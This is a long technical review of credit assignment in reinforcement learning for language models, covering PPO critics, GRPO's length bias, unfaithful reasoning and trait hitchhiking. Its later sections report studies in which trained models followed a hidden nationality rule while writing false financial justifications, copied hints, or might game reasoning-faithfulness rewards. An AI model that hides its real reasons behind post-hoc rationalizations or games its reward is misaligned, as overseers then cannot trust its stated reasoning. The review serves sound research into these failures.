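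A critic that gets the direction right 53% of the time is unlikely to have produced such gains by identifying good and bad steps. The main runs also used lambda = 1, so a wrong direction gives steps within a single response the wrong relative weight, but this error averages out over many responses. The distance between the estimate and the true value still matters because it adds noise.

The false claim about sin²x shows how much noise a critic can add. The true value after that claim was close to zero. Suppose it was 0.008 and the critic's estimate was 0.9. Almost every response from that point fails, and each later token in a failed response gets an advantage of −0.9, although little of what the model writes there could change the result. The average squared advantage is then about 0.8, a hundred times what it would be with an exact critic.

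Better levels are therefore a more likely explanation than better directions. On AIME problems, the log-odds critic had a lower average error than the standard critic at every position tested. Its training runs also had smaller gradients, and the model kept more variety in its output. The loss function contributed too. A standard critic improved when it trained with cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, instead of squared error, and the log-odds critic did badly with squared error.

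Wang and colleagues also report a larger improvement in the advantages. They compared the sign of each advantage with the sign of one computed using values from restarts, and agreement was 15 to 20 points higher than with PPO at the last four checkpoints. Much of this may come from how the measure treats zeros. When all 128 restarts end the same way as the original response, the reference advantage is exactly zero, so almost any critic estimate counts as a disagreement.

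The measured value stayed constant over more intervals in the PPO-trained model's responses than in those of the model trained with the new critic. At the last checkpoint, the shares were 51 percent and 32 percent. At all five checkpoints, the difference between the two models' shares was within two percentage points of the gain in sign agreement. Sign agreement may therefore mostly reflect how early the outcome of a response was settled.

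Runs with lambda below 1 test the directions more directly, because the critic's errors then bias the update. Wang and colleagues trained the critic alone for 200 steps, then tried lambda values of 0.95 and 0, and the log-odds critic still outperformed the standard one at both. They have not tested the log-odds critic on models above 9 billion parameters.

### Earlier measurements of critics

An earlier paper, *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), found that critics judge steps poorly. It estimated the value of each step in a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to competition problems by restarting from that step 256 times. The PPO critic's estimates differed from these by 0.11 on average, and it often rated hopeless positions as promising or the reverse. When choosing the best of five possible next steps from the same prefix, it did little better than chance for most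 of training.

Explained variance, the standard check on a critic, did not reveal the problem. It measures the share of the variation in final scores that the critic predicts, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally counts as good. A critic can score well on this measure by recognizing easy problems and nearly finished solutions, even if it cannot compare two steps from the same prefix. This critic's errors also grew as the response went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorized typical openings and generalized poorly to the more varied text that followed.

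As a remedy, VinePPO drops the critic and uses restarts during training as well. It restarts nine times from each step to estimate its value, and takes the difference between successive estimates as the advantage. Its average error was 0.03, but the test favored it because the reference values came from the same procedure with more samples. The training results are better evidence. On the competition problems, accuracy rose from 42.8 percent with PPO to 46.0 percent on the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 18.1 to 23.0 percent on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Each update took up to twice as long on the larger model and up to five times as long on the smaller one, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best score in less total time on both.

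Less noise would be the natural explanation for VinePPO's gain, since the PPO runs in this comparison also used lambda = 1, but one result doesn't fit. With a single restart per step, VinePPO still scored 19.9 percent on the small model, even though at uncertain points the difference between two single restarts is noisier than an advantage from even a mediocre critic. Another difference between the methods, or chance variation between runs, may have contributed.

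These responses had at most 1,024 tokens. PPO failed more visibly on long reasoning traces. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Soon after training began, its responses became much shorter and its scores fell. The answer checker ignored length, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

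Yuan and colleagues traced the shortening to how the critic was initialized. Developers often initialize a critic from a reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses. Such a network gives low scores to early prefixes because they look incomplete, so its estimates rise as the response goes on, regardless of the reasoning's quality. With lambda below 1, tokens get credit for this rise. If the estimate rises by 0.001 per token, then at lambda = 0.95 a token far from the end gets an undeserved advantage of 0.02. In the actual runs, this bias was largest for the earliest tokens, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortening to that imbalance.

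They also found that the critic learns the values of early prefixes in long responses mainly from its own inaccurate estimates. Many PPO implementations train the critic towards a mixture of the final score and its own later estimates, weighted by lambda. In a long response, the final score has almost no weight in the mixture for early prefixes.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO. They trained the critic on responses from the fixed starting model before any policy updates, and they used lambda = 1 for the critic's training targets while keeping a lower value for the policy. The length collapse disappeared, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 5.6 percent with plain PPO to 41.9 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for GRPO.

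The repaired critic was useful as more than a baseline. The score was 29.4 percent with the policy's lambda set to 1, but 41.3 percent at 0.95 and 41.9 percent at 0.99. At 0.95, the final reward has little effect on most tokens in a long response, so those tokens would have received no useful signal if the critic's estimates had contained no information about the steps. Yuan and colleagues did not compare their critic with restarts, so it is not known how often its estimates changed in the right direction.

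*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, added five more changes, including the length-dependent lambda that several later recipes adopted. It set α to 0.05, far below the 1.5 used for GLM-5.2. At that setting, the final score has a weight of about two billionths at the start of a long response, so the early tokens depend on the critic completely. The recipe scored 60 on AIME 2024, and removing one change at a time showed which ones mattered most:

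| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| VAPO without separate lambdas for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent lambda | 45 |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | 50 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The three largest losses came from removing changes to the critic or lambda. Three repeats of the full recipe peaked at 60 to 61, so the large differences are unlikely to be due to chance. VAPO's advantage did not carry over to the two smaller models in the October 2026 tests. It scored 2.6 points below PPO on one and matched it on the other. The description of the VAPO baseline in those tests mentions its clipping rule, length-dependent lambda and extra training on correct answers, but not critic pretraining, which had mattered most.

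### Keeping or dropping the critic

These measurements support some developers' decision to drop critics. At lambda = 1, a group's average reward can replace the critic's estimate as the baseline, which removes the need for a second network. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory needed for the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model, including its training state, at 112 gigabytes.

GRPO can still assign credit to individual tokens without a critic, because its updates to text found in both correct and incorrect responses largely cancel. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) used restarts to test whether the remaining effect favours useful tokens. Under repeated GRPO updates on one fixed batch, the tokens that training boosted had higher measured values than those it suppressed, and the gap widened with every update. This supports the claim that GRPO assigns some credit correctly,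 though a fixed batch is simpler than a full training run.

The case for keeping critics is that their failures came from poor training and that a good critic has what *VAPO* calls a "higher performance ceiling". The ByteDance results support the claim about training. Evidence for the higher ceiling is mixed, since some comparisons between well-tuned versions of PPO and GRPO favor PPO and others favor GRPO.

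A critic's accuracy also depends on what it has to judge. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) tested how often a critic gave a higher value to a prefix from a successful response than to one from a failed response. Near the end of the response, a standard PPO critic was right 78 percent of the time, and a critic with access to privileged information was right 94 percent of the time. These critics could still be no better than chance at judging whether the last paragraph helped, which is much harder than telling a nearly finished success from a nearly finished failure.

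*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) relies on the critic only for problems where it has passed a check. The method first runs the responses to each problem to the end and compares the critic's estimate with their average score, which is a small restart test built into training. It approves a problem once the error on that problem and the recent average error are both low enough and the model has solved the problem at least once. For most approved problems, the model then writes only a piece of up to 10,000 tokens, and the critic's estimate at the end of the piece replaces the final score. This is lambda = 0 applied to long pieces instead of single tokens. Responses to a quarter of the approved problems still run to the end so that the check continues.

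On olympiad proofs, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the method passed GRPO's best score of 18.5 percent using 2.5 times less computation for generating text. Its own best score was 20.6 percent, which is little more than one extra problem on a 60-problem test, so the reduction in computation is the more convincing result. Progress stopped early without the check on each problem. It also stopped early with pieces of 2,000 tokens, which suggests that the critic could judge long stretches of work better than short ones.

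*FOCUS* (2026) combines estimates from restarts with those from a learned critic. It runs a limited number of restarts from selected states, uses the results to correct the critic's estimates there, and trains the critic on the corrected values.

OPPO needs neither a critic nor restarts, because it derives its estimates from the known answer. Li and colleagues found that it beat GRPO by 0.7 points on responses of up to 256 tokens and by 10.8 points on those above 1,024. But the method works only if every advantage has the same sign as the response's final result. Without that rule, the AIME 2024 score fell from 49.5 to 43.0 percent, below GRPO's 46.4, and the reward began to fall after about 150 steps. The unrestricted method rewarded text in failed responses that resembled the correct answer, even when that text hadn't helped. OPPO's estimates were therefore useful for deciding how much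 to change a token's probability, but not whether to raise or lower it.

### From accuracy to behaviour

Most of this evidence concerns test scores. The clearest case of a critic's errors changing a model's behavior is the collapse in response length. In *VAPO*'s plain PPO runs, the model ended up answering without any reasoning. Removing only the critic's pretraining from the full recipe brought the collapse back. The reward was the same with and without it, so the collapse came from misattributed credit, not a faulty reward.

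That failure required both a large error in a consistent direction and a lambda below 1. Wang and colleagues measured wrong directions in runs at lambda = 1, where theory predicts noise and random drift but no steady growth of a particular habit. Like *VinePPO* and *OPPO*, their study tracked accuracy and general statistics such as output variety. None of the three measured whether useless asides or favourite phrases became more common as the critic's estimates got worse.

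## Training experiments on response length and unused reasoning

Response length is the easiest property of a model's responses to track during training. It often grows under outcome supervision, most famously in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where DeepSeek took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. The formulas of PPO and GRPO can also lengthen responses even when the extra text doesn't improve the score. Other experiments have tested whether a model uses its reasoning at all.

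### PPO with lambda below 1

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO favors long responses after failures and short ones after successes. Their theorem concerns the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, which here is the average advantage of a response's tokens with the sign reversed. If the critic's estimate barely changes from token to token and λ is below 1, the loss for a response of T tokens is roughly

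$$L \approx -\frac{R-V(s_T)}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

Suppose λ is 0.95, the critic's estimate is 0 throughout, and a wrong answer scores −0.5, as it did in the paper's PPO runs. The loss for a wrong answer is then 0.01 if the response is 1,000 tokens long and 0.001 if it is 10,000. For a correct answer, which scores 1, the loss is −0.02 at 1,000 tokens and −0.002 at 10,000. A lower loss is better, so the formula favors longer responses when the answer is wrong and shorter ones when it is correct.

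That ranking doesn't prove that training moves the model in the same direction. PPO changes only token probabilities, holding the advantages fixed, and cannot change the length of a response that has already been sampled.

The advantages of individual tokens lead to the same conclusion more directly. With a flat critic, a token's advantage is the difference between the reward and the critic's final estimate, R − V(s_T), multiplied by λ once for every token that follows. Suppose λ = 0.95 and the model can end its response now or write 100 more tokens, but will fail either way. The end marker gets −0.5, while the token that starts the continuation gets −0.5 × 0.95^100, or about −0.003, so training makes ending less likely. If the answer is right either way, ending gets 1 and continuing gets about 0.006, so training makes ending more likely. At λ = 1, both options get the same advantage, so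 training favors neither.

The effect depends on an inaccurate critic. A critic that had learned to predict −0.5 on a problem the model never solves would make every advantage zero. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that R − V(s_T) has the same sign as the reward.

To test the argument, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every attempt scored −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. Differences in score can't explain that growth, because every response got the same score. But the falling loss is weak evidence for the mechanism, since a critic gradually learning to predict −0.5 would also have reduced the loss.

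Fatemi and colleagues used three sets of four competition problems that the model sometimes solved, with average success rates from 16 to 37.5 percent before training. On all three sets, accuracy rose and responses became shorter rather than longer, under both PPO and GRPO.

They then used PPO on just eight problems to shorten the responses of two models that had learned to reason from R1's output. Average length fell by 54 percent for the smaller model and 40 percent for the larger. Average accuracy rose slightly, despite small losses in mathematics. The smaller model fell from 84.2 to 81.0 percent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, but gained 12.5 points on multiple-choice science questions.

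Other PPO experiments show that lambda alone doesn't determine length. Fatemi and colleagues recommend keeping it below 1 for stability, but *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) found steadier lengths and higher rewards at 1 than at 0.95, and its responses still grew as rewards rose. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) used 0.95 and got longer reasoning reliably only after adding a reward for length. Its recipe also penalized departures from the starting model at every token, which penalizes long responses more. In the runs that Yuan and colleagues diagnosed, lambda below 1 made response length collapse. Whether lambda below 1 lengthens or shortens responses depends on how the critic's errors change over the response. A critic whose estimates stay flat lengthens failed responses, while one whose estimates rise can shorten all responses.

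### GRPO's division by length

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, attribute part of the growth in responses under GRPO to its division by response length.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. In one attempt it has made a mistake, and its chance of success is now 10 percent whether it stops at 1,000 tokens or continues to 4,000. Before division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5, or −0.4. Dividing by response length gives −0.0004 for the token that stops and −0.0001 for the token that continues, so training shifts probability towards continuing. After a good start, with a 90 percent chance of success, the two tokens get +0.0004 and +0.0001, so training favors stopping. Wrong answers therefore tend to get longer and right answers shorter.

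Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response has more terms in its sum as well as a larger divisor, so its total weight does not shrink. That is true, but particular tokens determine whether a response is short or long, and each of those tokens carries less weight if the response turns out long. In their own theorem about correct GRPO responses, Fatemi and colleagues compare the first tokens of a short and a long response, and also find that the short one's is usually reinforced more strongly.

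Dr. GRPO corrects this bias by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each method. Responses grew longer as the reward rose with both methods, but only with GRPO did they keep growing after improvement in the reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, without losing accuracy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the division by length, because Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation as well.

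All five open-source PPO programs they examined had the same bias, including the one used for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. The growth in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s response length at lambda = 1 does not show that longer reasoning was useful, because the program still divided by response length.

Training on failures seems to make responses longer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested a simpler training method and got longer outputs from using both correct and incorrect responses than from using only correct ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that on hard training problems, where most attempts fail, the pressure towards length lasts until the model can solve most of them.

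The gap in length between right and wrong answers can have other causes, though. In a single run in *Residual Advantage* (2026), wrong answers grew to between 9,000 and 12,000 tokens, near the limit, while right answers stayed below about 4,000. The reward in that run penalized length only in right answers, so it did not discourage length in wrong ones. Answers to hard problems also tend to be longer and more often wrong.

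Sources disagree about how much the bias matters in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, presents Dr. GRPO as a standard fix. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, think the bias has little effect in GRPO because the updates from correct and incorrect responses roughly balance. They find a much larger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. In their setup, GSPO's clipping removed more incorrect responses than correct ones, so the correct ones dominated the update and the bias made responses shorter.

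### Is longer reasoning simply useful?

If extra reasoning helps a model find the right answer, accurate credit assignment would also make responses longer. The GSPO experiments support this explanation. Liu, Yin and colleagues removed the length bias by multiplying each response's contribution by its length. In a 30-billion-parameter model, average response length rose from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 76.7 to 83.6 percent. A 7-billion-parameter model also wrote longer responses and scored higher. Dr. GRPO also removed a length bias, but it made responses shorter.

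Response length also depended on the training problems. When an image-and-text model trained with GSPO on one set of science questions, its responses collapsed in length. They grew longer when the researchers added a set of mathematics problems that required more complex reasoning.

Accuracy and response length often increase together, which makes it hard to tell which caused which. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) introduces a method that assigns credit to individual tokens. The method beat GRPO by about 12 points on problems that GRPO solved some of the time, but its answers were also longer. They averaged 3,275 tokens on one model and 3,697 on another, compared with 1,208 and 1,621 for GRPO. The improvement may come from better credit assignment, more room to reason, or both. The paper acknowledges that separating these explanations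 would require a GRPO baseline with answers of similar length or with longer training.

Several results count against a general rule that reasoning lengthens as models improve:

- *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and their median response length fell during training.
- *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that lengths on MATH-500 stayed between 433 and 557 tokens in every run, close to the starting model's 466. On open-ended requests, models trained with a reward model wrote more as the training prompts became more open-ended, from 400 to 729 tokens.
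- Liu, Chen and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. Such phrases were more frequent in R1-Zero, but the responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

A more direct approach is to measure which parts of a trace raise the chance of success. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this by restarting the model 128 times from each of many points in a trace. Among correct responses to AIME 2024 problems, the chance of success rose more or less steadily in only 15 to 45 percent, depending on the model. Between 5 and 41 percent contained a sharp drop, often because the model had followed an unproductive approach. In up to 20 percent, the chance stayed near zero until a jump at the end, which usually meant a lucky guess.

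Some of the reasoning was clearly useful, since the first 20 percent of a stronger model's trace helped a weaker model with problems it had been unable to solve. A stretch of reasoning with no measured effect may also be necessary. If a model always does a long multiplication correctly, restarting it just before or just after the multiplication gives the same success rate, yet the model may fail if it has to answer without multiplying. This is because credit compares a step with what the model would otherwise have written, rather than with leaving the step out.

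Growth in response length alone is therefore poor evidence of misattributed credit. The evidence is stronger when length keeps rising after the score stops improving, or when changing the formula shortens responses without reducing accuracy.

### Measuring whether a model uses its reasoning

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2026) that training models to write out reasoning improves their accuracy, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside them. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test how outcome-only training affects the connection between the written reasoning and what happens inside the model.

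Causal importance is the extent to which the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace after each token k and make the model answer immediately. They compare p_k, the probability of its original answer at that point, with p_T, the probability after the full trace of T tokens:

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution covers two outcomes, giving that answer or not giving it. If the probability of giving it is 0.2 for the first 80 percent of the trace and 0.95 afterwards, causal importance is about 0.27, using natural logarithms. If the probability is 0.95 from the start, causal importance is zero.

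A low score can mean that the model never used its reasoning, but it can also mean that the trace has padding after a useful start. If the probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.95 after the first tenth of the trace, the score is only 0.03, even though the model needed that tenth.

Sufficiency measures whether the trace contains enough to work out the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to derive it twice, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A trace can pass with some steps missing. It can also fail despite sound reasoning if it doesn't repeat the numbers given in the question.

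The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks, including ciphers, geometry, matrix operations and logic puzzles. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low values rarely improved.

On a task that required a series of changes to a matrix, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results. On a number puzzle called futoshiki, one model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

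Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer immediately, without a reasoning trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, and on average 5 points better. On tasks where either measure had ended high, training with reasoning led to a final accuracy 18 points higher. This comparison resolves much of the ambiguity in causal importance, because if the traces had been padding after a useful start, the reasoning model would still have had an advantage.

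Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. That threshold comes from these 40 tasks and may not hold elsewhere. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low values on both measures for most tasks, while sufficiency generally improved for a 7-billion-parameter model.

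### Two remedies

The first remedy was to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero and collected worked solutions to them from a stronger model, o3-mini. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers, then ran the usual outcome-only training.

| Worked examples | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
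|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30 percent without examples and reached 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets. This changes how to interpret the immediate-answer experiment. Reasoning could help on these tasks, but the model's own reasoning wasn't good enough, and outcome-only training did not find better reasoning.

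The second remedy was to add one of the two measures to the reward. Rewarding either usually improved both, with accuracy about the same as under outcome-only training. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also removed paraphrases of the question before scoring. The improvement remained. The extra rewards did not reliably help on tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers. A model might also game a reward for causal importance by leaving its answer undecided until the end of the trace.

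### The vestigial reasoning hypothesis

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post from April 2025, proposes that much of a trained model's reasoning is left over from earlier in training. At first, stating a relevant fact in the trace makes a correct answer more likely, so training reinforces it. Later, the model learns to go from the prompt to the answer without writing the fact down. Stating the fact then no longer affects the score, so training doesn't push the model to drop it.

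The post describes such patterns as correlated with reward, but not necessarily a cause of it. However, the policy gradient gives no credit on average to text that doesn't affect the score. The hypothesis therefore fits the mathematics best if the text once helped and later stopped helping.

The main evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study that used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model to judge invented loan applications. The model wrote an analysis and then recommended approval or rejection. In the main experiment, a hidden rule rewarded the model for approving all Canadians and rejecting all Americans. After training, about 99.5 percent of its recommendations on 2,000 new applications followed the rule.

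The traces never gave nationality as a reason, though 42.8 percent mentioned it before training and 43.9 percent did after. Instead, the model wrote financial arguments that matched its decision. In two applications that differed only in nationality, it treated the same $1,090 yearly deficit as a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "post-hoc rationalization" for this kind of explanation, which is built backwards from a predetermined answer.

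For the forum post, Arditi made the trained model give its recommendation without a reasoning trace. The model followed the rule 73.6 percent of the time with the original instructions and 81.3 percent with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. The post concludes that the reasoning was vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But guessing would give 50 percent, so the model kept only 48 to 63 percent of its advantage over chance, and the reasoning may have helped it follow the rule.

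Another test suggests that the model was mostly following its trace. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 cases in which the trace did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application and kept the trace. About 85 percent of recommendations stayed the same. The figure was 75 percent when the model could add to the trace before deciding, and 37 percent when the researchers deleted the second half of the trace and let the model continue from there.

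One commenter explained this by suggesting that the model first decides from nationality, then uses the trace as an easily read record of the decision. The commenter expected the model to stop relying on the trace with longer or more varied training, because nationality is a more dependable guide. Arditi agreed that the trace works as a record, but replied that the study was about how models naturally learn in this setting. Another commenter noted that many traces end with a phrase such as "likely to repay the loan", which practically gives the recommendation. On either account, the loan traces are poor examples of vestigial text, because they conveyed the decision even though their stated reasons were false.

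A further result fits the hypothesis better. The researchers repeated the experiment with rules based on age, gender, education, occupation and net income. Training tended to make the use of an attribute in the reasoning more common if that use had correlated with correct answers before training, and less common if it had correlated with wrong ones. These changes were modest, but the recommendations came to follow nearly every rule almost perfectly.

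### Objections to the hypothesis

A commenter doubted that vestigial reasoning would still appear on familiar inputs after purely outcome-based training with a strong length penalty. The post's author agreed that the penalty would probably remove such reasoning, but warned that it might also encourage models to hide information in fewer words.

Another objection was that many problems need written steps because the model can't solve them at once. The author replied that a model might learn to do five steps at a time internally and still write out all twenty steps. That is possible, but the loan experiments don't test it, since their rules require no reasoning.

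The post also says that if models learned to write only what they needed, they would eventually write nothing on simple tasks, and that nobody seems to expect this. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) later used ordinary GRPO to train a model to answer questions about audio, and the model's responses shrank almost to nothing. Useless text can therefore disappear without a length penalty. One possible reason is that GRPO divides by response length, which favors shorter responses among correct ones.

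### Telling the causes apart

Unused reasoning could persist or grow because of random drift, a biased critic or a simple lack of pressure against it. A biased critic can't explain the results of Yu and colleagues or of Arditi and colleagues, because both used GRPO, which has no critic. Their main results don't separate the other two causes. Doing so would take repeated runs and changes to one setting at a time, with the following results expected if each cause acted alone:

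| Cause | Repeated runs | Larger batches | PPO with lambda = 1 | A small charge per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift | Trait rises in some, falls in others | Less change | Drift remains | Trait declines |
| Biased critic | Trait moves the same way each time | Same change | Systematic change stops | Trait declines only if the charge outweighs the bias |
| Lack of pressure | Trait stays near the level it had reached | No effect | No effect | Trait declines and accuracy holds |

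GRPO's division by response length needs a separate control because it also shifts length consistently in one direction. Dividing by a constant instead, with the rest of the formula unchanged, would show how much the division by length contributes to that shift.

To identify a true vestige, researchers would also need to test checkpoints saved during training. At each one, they could delete the passage, let the model finish its response, and see whether accuracy falls. If deletion lowers accuracy early in training but not later, the passage once helped and became unnecessary. If deletion never lowers accuracy, the passage must have spread in some other way, such as through drift or through weights shared with text that did help.

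## Training experiments on habits that grow alongside correct answers

A habit that doesn't help can still spread if it tends to occur in responses that score well. The same effect occurs in animal breeding. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call the equivalent in language models trait hitchhiking and measure it with an equation from evolutionary biology.

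### The Price equation

George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a language model, the population is the set of all responses it might write, each with its probability, and a training update takes the place of a generation.

Let z(y) be the trait score of response y, for example 1 if it contains an aside and 0 if it does not. Let ω(y) be the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's average level is then

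$$\Delta\bar z=\sum_y p_{\text{new}}(y)\,z(y)-\sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y)\,z(y)=\mathbb{E}[\omega z]-\mathbb{E}[z]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,z)$$

where the averages are over the old model's responses. The second step replaces each new probability with ω times the old one. The last step works because the new probabilities sum to 1, so ω averages 1 and E[z] equals E[ω]E[z]. The trait grows if the update raised the probability of responses that have it more than that of responses that lack it.

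Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Probability before | Probability after | ω | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an aside | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Wrong, without an aside | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0 |

The average of ω times the trait score is 0.4 × 1.25, or 0.5. Subtracting the old level of 0.4 gives a covariance of 0.1, which equals the increase in the aside's frequency. The reward affects this result only through ω.

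The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait score of a given response. This term is zero for any property of the text, because a flattering response stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for properties of the model's internal activity, which may change even when the model processes the same text.

For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the equation takes a simpler form. If a share p of responses has the trait, and ω averages ω₁ among them and ω₀ among the rest, then

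$$\Delta p = p\,(1-p)\,(\omega_1-\omega_0)$$

Each update multiplies the odds of the trait, p/(1 − p), by ω₁/ω₀. If this ratio stays at 1.1, a trait that starts at 1 percent reaches 50 percent after about 48 updates, and one that starts at 0.01 percent takes about 97. Selection cannot make a trait more common if it never occurs.

The probabilities of the responses to any single prompt sum to 1, so ω averages 1 on every prompt. Therefore, only differences between responses to the same prompt can change the trait's level. If a model tells jokes mainly on easy problems, jokes will correlate with correct answers across the whole training set, but that correlation alone does not make jokes more common.

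### Growth without misplaced credit

On average, training neither encourages nor discourages irrelevant text, but an aside can still become more common if training reinforces a useful setup that often leads into it. Suppose a model writes such a setup in half of its responses. It adds an aside in 60 percent of responses with the setup and 20 percent of those without it, so 40 percent of all responses contain an aside. Training then raises the share of responses with the setup to 80 percent. Even if the two rates of adding an aside stay the same, 52 percent of responses now contain one (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20). This share can grow to at most 60 percent, when every response has the setup.

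A perfect critic would give the same result, because all the credit in this example went to the setup, which did raise the expected reward. Better credit assignment therefore cannot stop this kind of hitchhiking. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the unwanted trait. That would give the aside a negative true advantage after either opening, but it works only for traits the developer has already noticed and can measure.

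Their broad definition of a hitchhiker covers any trait that the reward does not explicitly target and whose average covariance with ω over the run is not zero. Random drift meets this definition. So does careful working on a mathematics problem when the reward checks only the final answer, even if the working produces that answer. A hitchhiker is therefore a trait that moved with selection, whether or not it contributed to the score.

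Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a simulated policy small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward and a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, traits that correlated positively with quality became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

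Each response in this simulation is a single choice, so the model cannot keep the quality and drop the trait. A language model can often write the same solution without the aside, so in real training a habit is usually less closely tied to success than in the simulation. This weaker link makes the habit grow more slowly or level off at a lower frequency.

### The hint experiment

In the main language model experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each question had four options, and the prompt included a suggested answer, such as "My guess is B." The model earned a reward of 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, regardless of which answer the prompt suggested.

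The experiment had six conditions. In five of them, the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, and the sixth had no hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question.

To measure the influence of hints, the researchers showed the model 512 other questions, once with each of two different wrong hints. They recorded how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong option. The result is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for one that always copies them.

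Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. After training with hints that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or with no hints, the influence of hints was close to zero. The sum of the covariances over all updates matched the measured change to within 0.033 in every condition. The test worded its hints differently from the training data, so the models had learned more than a response to particular phrases.

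The pattern follows from what a hint was worth. Consider a model that cannot do the arithmetic and guesses, with a 25 percent chance of being right:

| Hints that are right | Chance that the suggested option is correct | Chance for each other option | True advantage of copying, compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | +0.25 |
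| 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 | +0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 | +0.65 |

When the hint is correct 25 percent of the time, it contains no information. When it is correct 10 percent of the time, the best strategy for this model would be to avoid the suggested option, which would lower the measure of influence to about −0.33. The trained models did not do this, but the incentive was weak because avoiding the hint raises the chance of success only from 25 to 30 percent.

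### Misplaced credit or a cue that later fails?

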